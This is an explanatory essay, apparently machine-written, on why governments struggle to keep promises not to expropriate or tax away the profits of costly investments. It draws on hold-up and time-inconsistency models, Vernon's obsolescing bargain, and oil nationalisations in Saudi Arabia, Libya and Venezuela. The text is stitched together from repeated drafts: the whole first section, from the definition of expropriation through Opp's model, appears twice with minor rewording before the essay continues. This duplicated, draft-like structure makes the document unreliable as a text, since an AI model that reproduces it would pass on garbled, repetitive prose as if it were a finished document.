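# Government promises not to expropriate or regulate away the profits of strategic technology

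## Why a promise to leave profits alone is hard to keep

Expropriation is a government's taking of property or control from its owners, with or without payment. Some governments have seized mines and factories outright. Others have left the owner in place but used taxes or rules to remove most of the property's value, which is called regulatory expropriation. Outright losses of ownership are fairly rare. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) cites a count of at least 1,535 firms that had to give up ownership in 76 developing countries between 1960 and 1976. By book value, those firms made up 4.4% of the foreign-owned stock in those countries. The count leaves out investors who never built because they feared expropriation.

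A government that wants private money for a costly technology has good reason to promise that it will leave the profits alone. Governments have made such promises to oil companies and to the owners of reactors and solar farms, and by 2026 the question had arisen for AI companies. The promise is easy to make before there are profits to take, but much harder to keep afterward, even for honest politicians.

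### Sunk money and broken plans

A promise to leave profits alone is hard to keep when the investment is sunk, meaning that the investor cannot recover the money by leaving. A company might build a plant that earns 30 million a year after wages, fuel and repairs. Before construction, the company will insist on keeping a good part of that 30 million, because it has lenders and shareholders to repay. After construction, it will keep the plant running for almost anything above zero, because closing it would not bring the money back. Once the plant opens, nearly all of the 30 million is therefore what economists call rent, or profit above what it takes to keep an investment in its present use, and the government can take it without causing the plant to close.

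The difficulty of keeping a promise to leave profits alone is a case of the hold-up problem, in which one party makes an investment that pays off only within a particular relationship, and the other party can then take some or all of the return. Private companies often solve this problem with a contract or a merger. *Political Risk as a Hold-Up Problem* (Shotts, 2015) notes that these remedies are hard to apply to a state because it is sovereign and its leaders often have short time horizons.

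The promise can fail even when the government is patient and wants only what is best for everyone. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed this for economic policy in general. A promise is time-inconsistent if making it is best today but keeping it is no longer best when it falls due. Patents are one of their examples. Once somebody has invented a drug, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but if inventors expect that, they will invent fewer drugs. Another example is a flood plain where the government would rather have no houses. If people build there anyway, the best policy is then to put up dams and levees, and people build because they expect this.

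Their two-period version shows where the mistake comes in. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂ to maximise a social objective S, which also depends on private decisions x₁ and x₂. People make decision x₁ in the first period, but with an eye on what π₂ will be. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ treats x₁ as history, and so it leaves this term out of its calculation:

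∂X₁/∂π₂ × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

Here X₁ and X₂ are the rules by which people respond to policy. The part before the bracket measures how much people change their earlier decision if they foresee the later policy. The bracket measures what that change is worth to society. For a plant, x₁ is the decision to build and π₂ is the tax on the finished plant. Unless one of the two parts is zero, the policy that looks best after the plant is built differs from the best plan.

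Kydland and Prescott do not blame the later official, who may well be weighing the entire future correctly. But nothing makes that official count an effect that has already happened, which is how the expectation of this decision influenced people who have since made their own. Eaton and Gersovitz (1982), in *A Theory of Expropriation and Deviations From Perfect Capital Mobility*, applied the argument to foreign investment. They found that when foreign investors compete with one another, a host country's expropriation is part of a plan that is consistent in this sense but worse for the country than one it could have bound itself to.

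### The price of a promise

The state taxes the plant's annual profit of 30 at 25%, which brings in 7.5 a year. If the state seized the plant and earned 20% less from it than the company did, it would collect 24 a year. So the promise holds only if breaking it would cost the state at least 16.5 a year in lost future investment.

Shotts's model has the same arithmetic with politics added. The state seizes if

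aP + B − C > tP

where P is the plant's long-run profit, a is the fraction of that profit the state could earn by itself, t is the tax rate, B is the political benefit of seizure (votes, jobs for supporters) and C is the political cost (an angry foreign government, hostile employees). Put in a = 0.8, t = 0.25 and P = 30, and C has to exceed B by 16.5 to protect the company.

Low taxes make the promise harder to keep, because a state that collects less of the profit has more to gain by taking the rest. The gap rises to 21 at a tax rate of 10% and falls to 9 at 50%.

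If profits rise tenfold, the 16.5 becomes 165, but what the government loses by breaking the promise probably doesn't rise tenfold as well. Wernerfelt and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Denying the Temptation to GRAB*, argue that a $200 million seizure frightens other investors more than a $100 million one, but hardly twice as much. They also expect popular pressure for seizure to grow with the profits. A promise that was believable when a plant earned ordinary profits can therefore stop being believable once the plant does well.

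This problem is worst for investors in risky projects. If a project costs 100 and has a 10% chance of earning 2,000 and a 90% chance of earning nothing, its expected return is 200, so it is worth doing. It would break even on average if the state took 50% of any earnings, but if the state takes 75%, the expected return drops to 50 and nobody invests. Such projects are politically exposed because the public sees the company that put in 100 and took out 2,000, but by then the nine failures that somebody had to pay for are out of sight.

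The threat of seizure also changes which projects investors choose when they do go ahead. Wernerfelt and Zeckhauser show that if seizure becomes likelier as profits rise, a firm can expect to lose more on a project with variable profits than on a steady one with the same average. Suppose one project always earns 200 and faces a 30% chance of seizure, for an expected loss of 60. Another is equally likely to earn 100, with a 10% chance of seizure, or 300, with a 50% chance. Its average profit and average risk of seizure are the same, but its expected loss is 80. Firms therefore tend to choose the steadier project, and the country misses out on the larger finds.

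The power to seize can leave a state poorer. In Shotts's model, a company that foresees seizure builds only if its short-run profits alone cover the cost of construction. Otherwise it doesn't build, and the government collects neither the 24 nor the 7.5.

### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon, who coordinated Harvard's Multinational Enterprise Project, had already described this as a pattern in dealings between multinational companies and their host countries. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), he called it the "obsolescing bargain". Eden, Lenway and Schuler lay out the sequence in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*.

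The company starts with the stronger bargaining position. The host country may have copper but lack the capital and skill to mine it, and the company could go to another country with copper, so the host offers generous terms. Once the company has built shafts and smelters, it cannot move them, which gives the government leverage. If the mine earns far more than either side expected, and the money visibly goes to a foreign head office, the original terms begin to look like a bad deal for the country. Meanwhile the local economy develops, local competitors appear, and the country needs the company less each year. *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000) quotes Vernon's version of the host's question after entry, "What have you done for me lately?" The government then asks for more, which may mean anything from higher taxes to the whole mine.

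The outcome depends partly on what the company does in the meantime. Eden and colleagues summarise Theodore Moran's study of Chile's 1971 nationalisation of its copper mines. Kennecott, an American company that had built up allies inside and outside Chile, got nearly full compensation. Anaconda, another American company, had no domestic allies and, by Moran's 1973 account, got nothing.

### Why anyone invests at all

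Thomas and Worrall's model explains why people build things in countries that can seize them, even though the argument so far implies that they never should. It also explains why they do so in an unusual way.

With a single round of investment the state would certainly seize, and the company, knowing this, would stay away. A known last round has the same effect. So the model has no last round. Each year the company chooses how much to invest, luck then determines the output, and finally the state either accepts the agreed payment or confiscates all the output. If it confiscates, the company never comes back. The state therefore keeps to the deal in a given year only if

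t + αV ≥ r

Here t is the agreed payment (no longer a tax rate), r is that year's total output, V is the value of everything the state expects from next year onward, and α is the discount factor, the weight the state puts on next year's money compared with this year's. The company stays only while it expects no loss from staying.

Thomas and Worrall show that when the state would otherwise be tempted to expropriate, both sides can do better by delaying the state's payments than by fixing the investment and the state's share for good. A state that discounts the future at the same rate as the company will accept the delay if the later payment is large enough to make up for it. At the start, the promised payments are too far off to be worth much to the state, so the company has to keep its investment small. As the payment date approaches, the state has more to lose by expropriating, and the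 company can safely invest more. After a year of high output, the company has to promise the state more because there is more to seize. Investment rises with those promises and never falls back.

In the paper's numerical example, half the years yield nothing, half yield four times the square root of the investment, and the efficient investment is 1. With a discount factor of 7/8, the company starts by investing about 26% of the efficient amount. Investment rises to 43% after one good year, 71% after a second and 100% after a third, while bad years leave it unchanged. As investment rises to the efficient level, the value of the company's expected future profits falls from about 5.6 to 4.4, and the value of the state's expected receipts rises from 1.8 to 3.6. If the discount factor is below 2/3, investment never reaches the efficient level and the state eventually gets all the expected profit.

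So the company's share declines over time, as in Vernon's bargain, but here the decline was part of the deal from the beginning. It happens without the host country learning to run a mine or either side cheating. Thomas and Worrall offer this as an explanation of tax holidays, and of why companies build in stages when engineers would rather build everything at once. Imperial Oil cancelled its tar sands project at Cold Lake in Canada in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy programme, and later resumed it in six stages.

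The company's threat never to return is a weak point, because the company would presumably come back if it could make money by doing so, and the state knows this. Thomas and Worrall rework the model with a milder punishment that neither side would want to renegotiate. They find the same pattern, but the state must be more patient. In a simple case without luck, the discount factor needed to reach efficient investment rises from 0.5 to about 0.71.

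A more serious limitation is that this argument depends on the state wanting another round of private investment. A government that thinks it will never need another plant from private investors has no V to protect.

### Companies the state cannot replace

Researchers who looked for the obsolescing bargain outside mining and oil mostly found a weaker version or none. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, used data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. He found that bargaining power explained the outcomes but had no built-in tendency to shift to the host country. It could shift where the technology was mature and the subsidiary operated more or less on its own. The company's position eroded very slowly, and could even improve, where technology kept changing and production was spread across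 many countries. Vernon himself had thought that companies regained their initial advantage when their industry's technology grew more demanding.

A promise to leave profits alone is hard to keep when the state could earn a large share of the plant's profit by itself. This share is *a* in Shotts's inequality. If it were only 30%, seizure would bring in 9 a year instead of 24, and the state would gain little because it already gets 7.5 in tax.

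Opp (2008), in *Expropriation Risk and Technology*, builds this into a repeated game like Thomas and Worrall's, who had assumed that the state could not run the project at all. Opp gives the state some ability to do so and asks how much is too much. In his model, private investment is possible only if the share of the company's efficient profit that the state could earn alone is below

δ^(k/(1−k))

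where δ is the state's discount factor and output equals investment raised to the power k. With the values Opp uses for his illustration, δ = 0.75 and k = 0.7, the limit is about 51%. A state that could run the business 80% as well, like the one in the worked example, would need a discount factor of about 0.91 before anyone could trust it. Competence, in other words, makes a government less believable. Opp also works out what happens when a state suddenly becomes impatient, through a change of regime or a cash crisis. It seizes the least technology-intensive sectors first, and this fits Kobrin's records of actual expropriations, in which extraction and utilities ran a higher risk than manufacturing and trade.

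How much comfort should a high-technology company take from this? Less than it first appears, I think the numbers suggest.

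## Why a promise to leave profits alone is hard to keep

Expropriation is a government's taking of property or control from its owners, with or without payment. Some governments have seized mines and factories outright. Others have left the owner in place but used taxes or rules to take most of the property's value, which is called regulatory expropriation. Outright losses of ownership are fairly rare. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) cites a count of at least 1,535 firms that had to give up ownership in 76 developing countries between 1960 and 1976. Those firms made up 4.4% of the foreign-owned stock in those countries by book value. The count does not include investors who never built because they feared expropriation.

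A government that wants private investment in a costly technology has good reason to promise that it will leave the profits alone. Governments have made such promises to oil companies, reactor owners and solar farms, and by 2026 the question had come up for AI companies too. The promise is easy to make before there are any profits to take, but much harder to keep once there are, even for honest politicians.

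### Sunk money and broken plans

The problem starts with sunk investment, which is money that investors cannot recover by leaving. Suppose a company builds a plant that earns 30 million a year after wages, fuel and repairs. Before construction, the company will insist on keeping a good part of that 30 million, because it has lenders and shareholders to repay. After construction, it will keep the plant running for almost anything above zero, since closing it would not bring the money back. Economists define rent as profit above what is needed to keep an investment in its present use. By that definition, nearly all of the 30 million becomes rent once the plant opens, so the government can take it and the plant will still run.

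This is a hold-up problem, in which one party makes an investment that pays off only within a particular relationship, and the other party can then take some or all of the return. Private companies often solve it with a contract or a merger. Shotts (2015) notes in *Political Risk as a Hold-Up Problem* that these remedies are hard to apply to a state, which is sovereign and whose leaders often have short time horizons.

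The promise can fail even when the government is patient and wants only what is best for everyone. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed this for economic policy in general. A promise is time-inconsistent if it is best to make it today but no longer best to keep it when it falls due. Patents are one of their examples. Once somebody has invented a drug, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but if inventors expect that, they will invent fewer drugs. Another example is a flood plain where the government would rather have no houses. Once people have built there, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees, and people build because they expect this.

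Their two-period version shows where the plan goes wrong. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂ to maximise a social objective S, which also depends on private decisions x₁ and x₂. People make decision x₁ in the first period, but with an eye on what π₂ will be. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ treats x₁ as history, and so it leaves this term out of its calculation:

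∂X₁/∂π₂ × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

Here X₁ and X₂ are the rules by which people respond to policy. The term before the bracket measures how much people change their earlier decision if they foresee the later policy. The bracket measures what that change is worth to society. For a plant, x₁ is the decision to build and π₂ is the tax on the finished building. Unless either term is zero, the policy that looks best once the earlier decision has been made differs from the best plan.

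Kydland and Prescott do not blame the later official, who may well be weighing the entire future correctly. But nothing makes that official consider how expectations of this decision influenced choices people have already made. Eaton and Gersovitz (1982), in *A Theory of Expropriation and Deviations From Perfect Capital Mobility*, applied the argument to foreign investment. They found that when a host country faces competing foreign investors, expropriation is part of this kind of plan, which is consistent at every step but worse than the best plan.

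### The price of a promise

The state taxes the plant's annual profit of 30 at 25%, so it collects 7.5 a year. If it seized the plant and made 20% less profit than the company did, it would collect 24 a year, a gain of 16.5. So the promise holds only if breaking it would cost the state at least 16.5 a year in lost future investment.

Shotts's model has the same arithmetic with politics added. The state seizes if

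aP + B − C > tP

where P is the plant's long-run profit, a is the fraction of that profit the state could earn by itself, t is the tax rate, B is the political benefit of seizure (votes, jobs for supporters) and C is the political cost (an angry foreign government, hostile employees). Put in a = 0.8, t = 0.25 and P = 30, and C has to exceed B by 16.5 to protect the company.

Low taxes make the promise harder to keep, because a state that collects less of the profit in tax has more to gain by taking the rest. The gap rises to 21 at a tax rate of 10% and falls to 9 at a rate of 50%.

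If profits rise tenfold, the 16.5 becomes 165, but what the government loses by breaking its promise probably rises less than tenfold. Wernerfelt and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Denying the Temptation to GRAB*, argue that a $200 million seizure frightens other investors more than a $100 million one, but hardly twice as much. They also expect popular pressure for seizure to grow with the profits. A promise that was believable when a plant earned ordinary profits can therefore stop being believable when its profits grow.

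The prospect of the state taking profits deters investment in risky projects most. For example, a project that costs 100 and has a 10% chance of earning 2,000, and otherwise earns nothing, has an expected return of 200, so it is worth doing. If the state takes 50% of any success, investors only break even on average. If it takes 75%, the expected return drops to 50 and nobody invests. Such projects are politically exposed because the public sees a company that put in 100 and took out 2,000, but by then no longer sees the nine failures that somebody had to pay for.

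Even investors who do go ahead will choose different projects. Wernerfelt and Zeckhauser show that if seizure becomes likelier as profits rise, a firm loses more on a variable project than on a steady one with the same average profit. Suppose one project earns 200 for certain and faces a 30% chance of seizure, for an expected loss of 60. Another is equally likely to earn 100 or 300, and the chance of seizure is 10% if it earns 100 and 50% if it earns 300. The average profit and average chance of seizure are the same, but the expected loss is now 80. Firms therefore favor steadier projects, and the country forgoes the larger finds.

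The power to seize a company can leave a government poorer. In Shotts's model, a company that expects to be seized builds only if its short-run profits alone would cover the cost of construction. Otherwise it stays away, and the government collects nothing from it.

### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon, who coordinated Harvard's Multinational Enterprise Project, had already described a similar pattern in the dealings between multinational companies and their host countries. He set out the idea, known as the obsolescing bargain, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Eden, Lenway and Schuler lay out the sequence in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*.

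Before it invests, the company has the stronger bargaining position. The host country may have copper, for example, but not the capital or skill to mine it, and the company could go to another country with copper. So the host offers generous terms. Once the company has built its shafts and smelters, it cannot move them, which gives the government leverage. If the mine earns far more than either side expected, and the money visibly goes to a foreign head office, the original terms begin to look like a bad deal for the country. Meanwhile, the local economy develops, local competitors appear, and the country needs the company less each year. Eden (2000), in *The realist adjusts the sails*, quotes Vernon's version of the host's question after the company's entry: "What have you done for me lately?" The government then asks for more, which may mean anything from higher taxes to the whole mine.

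How a company fares when a government breaks such a promise depends partly on what the company did beforehand. Eden and colleagues summarise Theodore Moran's study of the Chilean copper industry, whose American-owned mines the government nationalised in 1971. Kennecott, which had built up allies inside and outside Chile, got nearly full compensation. Anaconda had no domestic allies and, by Moran's 1973 account, got nothing.

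### Why anyone invests at all

People build in countries that can seize the result, even though the argument so far implies that hardly anyone should. Thomas and Worrall's model explains why, and why they go about it in an unusual way.

With a single round of investment the state would certainly seize, and the company, knowing this, would stay away. A known last round has the same effect. So the model has no last round. Each year the company chooses how much to invest, luck then determines the output, and finally the state either accepts the agreed payment or confiscates all the output. If it confiscates, the company never comes back. The state therefore keeps to the deal in a given year only if

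t + αV ≥ r

In this formula, t is the agreed payment (no longer a tax rate), r is that year's total output, V is the value of everything the state expects from next year onward, and α is the discount factor, the weight the state puts on next year's money compared with this year's. The company stays only while it expects no loss from staying.

Thomas and Worrall show that when a contract with fixed investment and a fixed state share would force the company to underinvest, the two sides can do better by delaying the state's payments. A state that discounts the future at the same rate as the company will accept the delay if the later payment is large enough to make up for it. At the start, the state has little to lose by seizing the company's output, so the company has to keep its investment small. As the payment date approaches, the state has more to lose, and the company can safely invest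 more. After a good year, the company may have to promise the state more, because a larger output is more tempting to seize. Investment rises with those promises and never falls back.

In their numerical example, investment yields nothing in half the years and four times its square root in the other half, and the efficient investment is 1. With a discount factor of 7/8, the company starts by investing about 26% of the efficient amount. This rises to 43% after one good year, 71% after a second and 100% after a third, while bad years leave it unchanged. As investment rises to the efficient level, the value of the company's expected future profits falls from about 5.6 to 4.4, and the value of the state's expected receipts rises from 1.8 to 3.6. If the discount factor is below 2/3, investment never reaches the efficient level and the state eventually gets all the expected profit.

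The company's share declines here too, as in Vernon's bargain, but the decline was in the deal from the beginning and doesn't depend on anyone learning to run a mine or cheating. Thomas and Worrall use this to explain tax holidays. It also fits companies that build in stages when engineers would rather build all at once. Imperial Oil cancelled its tar sands project at Cold Lake in Canada in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy programme, and later resumed it in six stages.

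One weak point is the company's threat never to return, because a company that could make money by coming back presumably would, and the state knows it. Thomas and Worrall rework the model with a milder punishment that the two sides would have no reason to renegotiate. The same pattern holds, but the state has to be more patient. In a simple case without luck, the discount factor needed for efficient investment rises from 0.5 to about 0.71.

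A more serious limitation is that the promise is credible only if the state wants more private investment later. A government that thinks it will never need private investors to build another plant has no V to protect.

### Companies the state cannot replace

Researchers who looked for the obsolescing bargain in manufacturing mostly found a weaker version or none. Kobrin's *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (1987) used data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. He found that bargaining power explained the outcomes, but that it had no built-in tendency to pass to the host. Power could shift to the host where the technology was mature and the company's operations were not tightly linked across borders. Where technology kept changing and global integration was spreading, the bargain eroded very slowly, and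 the company's position could even improve. Vernon had allowed for something similar, since he thought companies regained their initial advantage when their industry's technology grew more demanding.

The state's gain from seizing the plant depends on *a* in Shotts's inequality, the share of the plant's profit that the state could earn by itself. If that share were 30%, seizure would bring in 9 a year instead of 24, only 1.5 more than the 7.5 the state gets in tax.

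Opp (2008), in *Expropriation Risk and Technology*, builds this into a repeated game like Thomas and Worrall's, who had assumed that the state could not run the project at all. Opp gives the state some ability to do so and asks how much is too much. In his model, private investment is possible only if the share of the company's efficient profit that the state could earn alone is no higher than

δ^(k/(1−k))

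where δ is the state's discount factor and output equals investment raised to the power k. With the values Opp uses for one of his illustrations, δ = 0.75 and k = 0.7, the limit is about 51%. A state that could run the business 80% as well, like the one in the worked example, would need a discount factor of about 0.91 before anyone could trust it. Competence makes a government less believable. Opp also works out what happens when a state suddenly becomes impatient, through a change of regime or a cash crisis. Unless companies band together to punish it, it seizes the least technology-intensive sectors first. This fits Kobrin's records of actual expropriations, in which extraction and utilities ran a higher risk than manufacturing and trade.

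This is some comfort to a high-technology company, but Kobrin measured bargaining success by the share of the subsidiary that the parent company owned, which a special tax would not change. In the worked example, the state could raise its tax from 25% to 80% and collect the same 24 a year that seizure would bring. The company's own engineers would still run the plant, so the state's incompetence, which protects the company against seizure, would do very little to protect it against the tax.

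### Ways of taking

Governments can take or reduce an investor's profits in several ways, which differ in what the owner keeps and in whether someone else must be able to run the business.

| Way of taking | What the owner keeps | Must someone else run the business? |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | Whatever compensation the state pays | Yes, the state |
| Forced sale | A price agreed under threat | Yes, the buyer |
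| Special tax, such as a windfall tax on profits judged unexpectedly or undeservedly high | The business and the income left after tax | No |
| Price control | The business, at lower revenue; customers get the difference | No |
| Prohibition | Assets without the right to use them | No, the business stops |
| Equity demanded for a permit | The permit and the remaining shares | No |

Shotts uses the term creeping expropriation for changes to tax law, intellectual property protection or regulation that reduce a company's profits. He also includes currency controls, which stop a foreign company from taking its profits home. Rich democracies use these tools too. Thomas and Worrall note that Britain changed its basic tax rate on North Sea oil several times between 1978 and 1982, taking it from 45% to 75%.

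Prohibition differs from the other cases because it brings the state no money. In the worked example, the state would lose its 7.5 a year in tax. A government that bans a business therefore has some other motive, such as safety or votes, and a promise designed around its desire for revenue will not stop it.

### Ways of making the promise believable

A commitment device is an arrangement that penalizes a party for breaking a promise or prevents it from doing so. Reputation is the easiest to set up, and it is the device in Thomas and Worrall's model. But the value of a good reputation grows more slowly than what a government could gain by breaking its promise, and reputation matters only to a government that wants more investment.

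Outsiders can threaten a penalty for expropriation, but the threat stops deterring once they impose it. In 1962 the US Congress passed the Hickenlooper Amendment, which required the president to suspend aid to any country that took American property and failed to meet its obligations within six months. The United States invoked it once, in 1963, against Sri Lanka, which had nationalised some oil companies' distribution facilities. With the aid already lost, the Sri Lankan government went on to nationalise nearly all the rest.

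Courts can order a state to pay, and US law requires just compensation when the government takes property. Investors also ask for stabilisation clauses, contract terms in which a state promises not to apply later changes of law to them. But a domestic court belongs to the state that made the promise, so foreign investors often prefer a treaty with investment arbitration, which lets them sue the state before a private tribunal. In *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal (2015) accept that such treaties can overcome the hold-up problem, but argue that poor countries may sign them because of competition for investment. A few countries that sign early may draw investment away from their rivals, which then have to sign as well. In the end, all of them have given up their freedom to renegotiate and may be worse off than if none had signed. Vernon, according to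 Eden, had a different objection, that the treaties promised little and were easy to breach.

Shared ownership reduces what the state can gain by seizing a firm. If the government already gets half the profits through shares and taxes, seizing the plant in the worked example brings in 9 more a year instead of 16.5. A cap on profits, written into the contract at the start, has a similar effect. Wernerfelt and Zeckhauser credit Eduardo Engel and Ronald Fischer with showing that a cap can protect a firm in the years when its profits would otherwise be most tempting to seize. But the cap has to be high enough to make up for the risk of failure. The investor with a 10% chance of 2,000 needs to keep at least 1,000 of it.

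The most direct solution is for the government to set money aside. Opp observes that it could pledge enough collateral abroad, for example in a Swiss bank account that passes to the company if the state violates its property rights. For the plant in the example, which is worth 600, the deposit would have to match a gain of 16.5 a year. At 5% interest that means about 330, and a government that could set aside that much might not have needed the investor.

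A country can also try to bind its own rulers. Douglass North and Barry Weingast made the best-known case for this in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), about England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688. Stuart kings had forced their subjects to lend them money and repaid it late or not at all. After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise and spend money, and the king could not remove judges as easily. North and Weingast argued that these limits made the government's promises believable, citing the fact that the state could soon borrow far more than before, and in time at much lower interest. Parliament, however, remained free to tax whomever it liked.

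In 2003, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales gave a rival explanation of what makes property secure, which Opp builds on. They argued from history that creating an institution is not enough, and that property became secure as private owners got better at managing their assets. If that is right, an owner is safe while nobody else can run the business as well, and becomes less safe as others learn how, whatever the constitution.

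## Oil concessions and their renegotiation

An oil concession gives a company the right to search for oil in an area and sell what it finds, in return for payments to the state. It usually runs for decades, and nobody knows how much oil there is when the two sides sign it. This leaves concessions open to Vernon's obsolescing bargain. Saudi Arabia, Libya and Venezuela all reopened their concessions, with very different results for the companies.

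### Aramco

In 1933 Saudi Arabia was short of cash and had no proven oil. It gave Standard Oil of California a 60-year concession in exchange for loans in gold and a royalty of four gold shillings a ton, and it exempted the company from Saudi taxes. By the late 1940s the business, now called Aramco and owned by four American oil firms, had become enormous, and the Saudi government wanted more of the profit. Venezuela had already obtained half the profits of its own oil industry, and at the end of 1950 Aramco agreed to the same split with Saudi Arabia.

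The Saudi king raised the new revenue through an income tax, which the concession had ruled out. Aramco could afford to consent because American law let it subtract foreign income tax from its US tax bill. Much of the king's new revenue was therefore money that Aramco would otherwise have paid to the US Treasury.

Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, argues that an even split of profits helped to keep Aramco in private hands. He compares Saudi Arabia with Iran, where the division of profits consistently favoured Britain between 1930 and 1950. Iran nationalised its oil in 1951, whereas Saudi Arabia did not start until 1974 or finish until 1980. Two countries are too few to show that the split caused the difference, though, and the embargo that foreign governments imposed on Iran's oil after nationalisation may also have deterred Saudi Arabia.

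Saudi Arabia bought Aramco's Saudi operations in stages, under an arrangement called participation. The state took 25% in 1973, raised its stake to 60% in 1974 and owned all of them by 1980. It paid compensation at book value, which covers equipment and buildings but excludes the oil still in the ground, where nearly all the value lay. The four American firms stayed on to help run the fields for a fee and kept buying and marketing much of the crude, so the kingdom gained the oil rent without losing their expertise.

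### Libya and the stabilisation clause

Libya had made a firmer promise. Its concessions contained a stabilisation clause, which barred the state from altering a company's contractual rights without the company's consent, and they provided for an outside arbitrator to settle disputes. Muammar Gaddafi took power in 1969, and in December 1971 his government nationalised BP's concession to punish Britain for letting Iran occupy three islands in the Persian Gulf. In 1973 it took 51% of several other companies' holdings, including those that Texaco shared with Standard Oil of California. It took the rest of Texaco and Standard's shared holdings early in 1974.

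Texaco and its partner went to arbitration. Libya refused to take part, so the president of the International Court of Justice appointed a sole arbitrator, the French jurist René-Jean Dupuy. Libya maintained that nationalisation is an act of sovereignty, which no contract can restrain. Dupuy answered in his 1977 award that a state also exercises its sovereignty when it binds itself for a limited time. He held the clause binding and ordered Libya to give the concessions back.

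Libya kept them. Later that year the companies settled for $152 million worth of Libyan crude, delivered over 15 months.

Other arbitrators gave such clauses less force. Two of them ruled on very similar Libyan contracts and declined to order the concessions returned. One instead awarded LIAMCO, another American-owned company, about $80 million. In 1982 a tribunal in a Kuwaiti case held that a general promise of stability did not rule out nationalisation during a 60-year concession, and that a state would have to give up so large a power expressly. All these tribunals rejected the idea that a state could break its contracts without paying compensation. But in practice a stabilisation clause gave the company a claim for money, which it then had to collect or bargain away. Many later contracts likewise let the law change but oblige the state to make up the company's loss.

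Some oil companies stayed in Libya. Occidental, an American company that depended heavily on its Libyan wells, accepted a 51% state stake in its operations there in 1973 and kept producing.

### High prices and few constraints

The Libyan and Saudi takeovers were part of a wave. In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) studied oil nationalisations worldwide from 1960 to 2006. They reported 73 in a VoxEU column on an earlier version of the paper, which stopped at 2002. Most took place in the 1970s, when oil was expensive. Nationalisation virtually disappeared when the price fell in the 1980s and 1990s, then returned when prices were high again in the 2000s.

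High oil prices can lead a government to seize an oil company, even though a tax that rises with the price could collect most of the windfall and leave the more efficient company in charge. Guriev and his co-authors argue that nobody can enforce a contract to tax this way, because the government is both a party to it and the enforcer. As in Thomas and Worrall's model, the government honors the contract only to preserve future dealings, and a price spike can make seizure worth more than those dealings. Checks on the ruler should help, because they make it harder to trade the country's long-term interest for quick money.

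To test this, they extended Kobrin's records of expropriation and found that a country was more likely to nationalise in years when the oil price was above its long-term trend, and in years when its political institutions were weak. The result also held when they compared each country only with itself at other times, which rules out the explanation that some countries are prone to nationalising and also happen to be badly governed.

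Mahdavi's study gives a sense of the size of the effect. It covers 62 oil-producing countries from 1945 to 2005.

| Change | Predicted chance of nationalisation in a given year |
|---|---|
| Oil price rises from average to three standard deviations above | From about 1% to 4% |
| Country goes from full autocracy to full democracy | From 3% to under 1% |
| Country joins OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel | From 1% to just under 5% |

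These yearly chances are small, but they accumulate over the life of a concession. At 1% a year, a company has about a 26% chance of losing its concession within 30 years, and at 4% the chance is about 71%. In 1974, after the largest one-year price rise in the data, the model's estimate for Qatar rose from 35% to 62%. The estimate for the United States reached 10% that year, but the country never nationalised.

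The estimated effect of oil prices depends heavily on data from the 1970s. Early in that decade, prices were high, OPEC was at its most confident, and governments were watching one another. Mahdavi finds that a nationalisation in one country raises the odds elsewhere for up to four years, probably because the first government to act shows that it can escape punishment. The 73 cases therefore provide less evidence than 73 independent ones would. His evidence on democracy is also weaker than his evidence on prices. He counts a nationalisation when a state sets up a majority-owned oil company, and then drops the country from the data unless it privatises again. Under this rule, Canada's creation of Petro-Canada in 1975 counts as a nationalisation, but Venezuela's actions in 2007 cannot.

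### Venezuela's one per cent royalty

Venezuela nationalised its oil industry in 1976, taking over the assets of Exxon, Shell and Gulf. In the 1990s it invited foreign companies back, and Exxon was among those that returned.

Hajzler's *Resource-based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies* uses data on 42 developing countries between 1993 and 2006. The primary sector, chiefly mining and petroleum, typically accounts for around 40% of expropriations but about 22% of output. Resources made up 35% of foreign direct investment in the countries that had expropriated, against 16% in those that had not. This is surprising because one would expect resource investors to avoid countries that expropriate, and the expropriating countries' economies did not depend noticeably more on resources.

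Hajzler's explanation is that a government owns the minerals and can sell the right to them cheaply. Suppose an investor needs to get back 110 on average for every 100 put in, and sees a 40% chance of losing everything. The project then has to return about 183 if the government leaves it alone. A government that wanted a car factory on those terms would have to pay the extra 73 from its budget, whereas one that wants an oilfield can charge less for the oil. In his model, very risky countries gain by selling the rights cheaply, even though they will sometimes seize the investment, while fairly safe countries do better by keeping foreigners out of their oilfields to avoid the temptation to seize them.

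The model would account for countries like Bolivia, which expropriated Standard Oil in 1937, gave concessions to Gulf Oil in the 1960s, expropriated those in 1969, and took control from a new set of companies in 2006. But cheap mineral rights could also be explained by officials who take bribes or negotiate badly, and Hajzler concedes that contracts are too secret for anyone to check whether risky countries charge less. The comparison of 35% with 16% also has a weakness, because a country with many foreign-owned mines has more to expropriate and is therefore more likely to be in the expropriating group.

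Venezuela charged less, setting the royalty at 1% of revenues in many of the new contracts. It particularly wanted investment in the Orinoco Belt, whose oil is so thick that companies had to build expensive plants to make it saleable to refineries. Oil was cheap at the time, so the plants might not have been profitable. But with a 1% royalty, a $40 rise in the price of a barrel brings the state 40 cents and leaves the company $39.60 before income tax. An arrangement that is comfortable while oil is cheap therefore becomes very provocative when the price rises.

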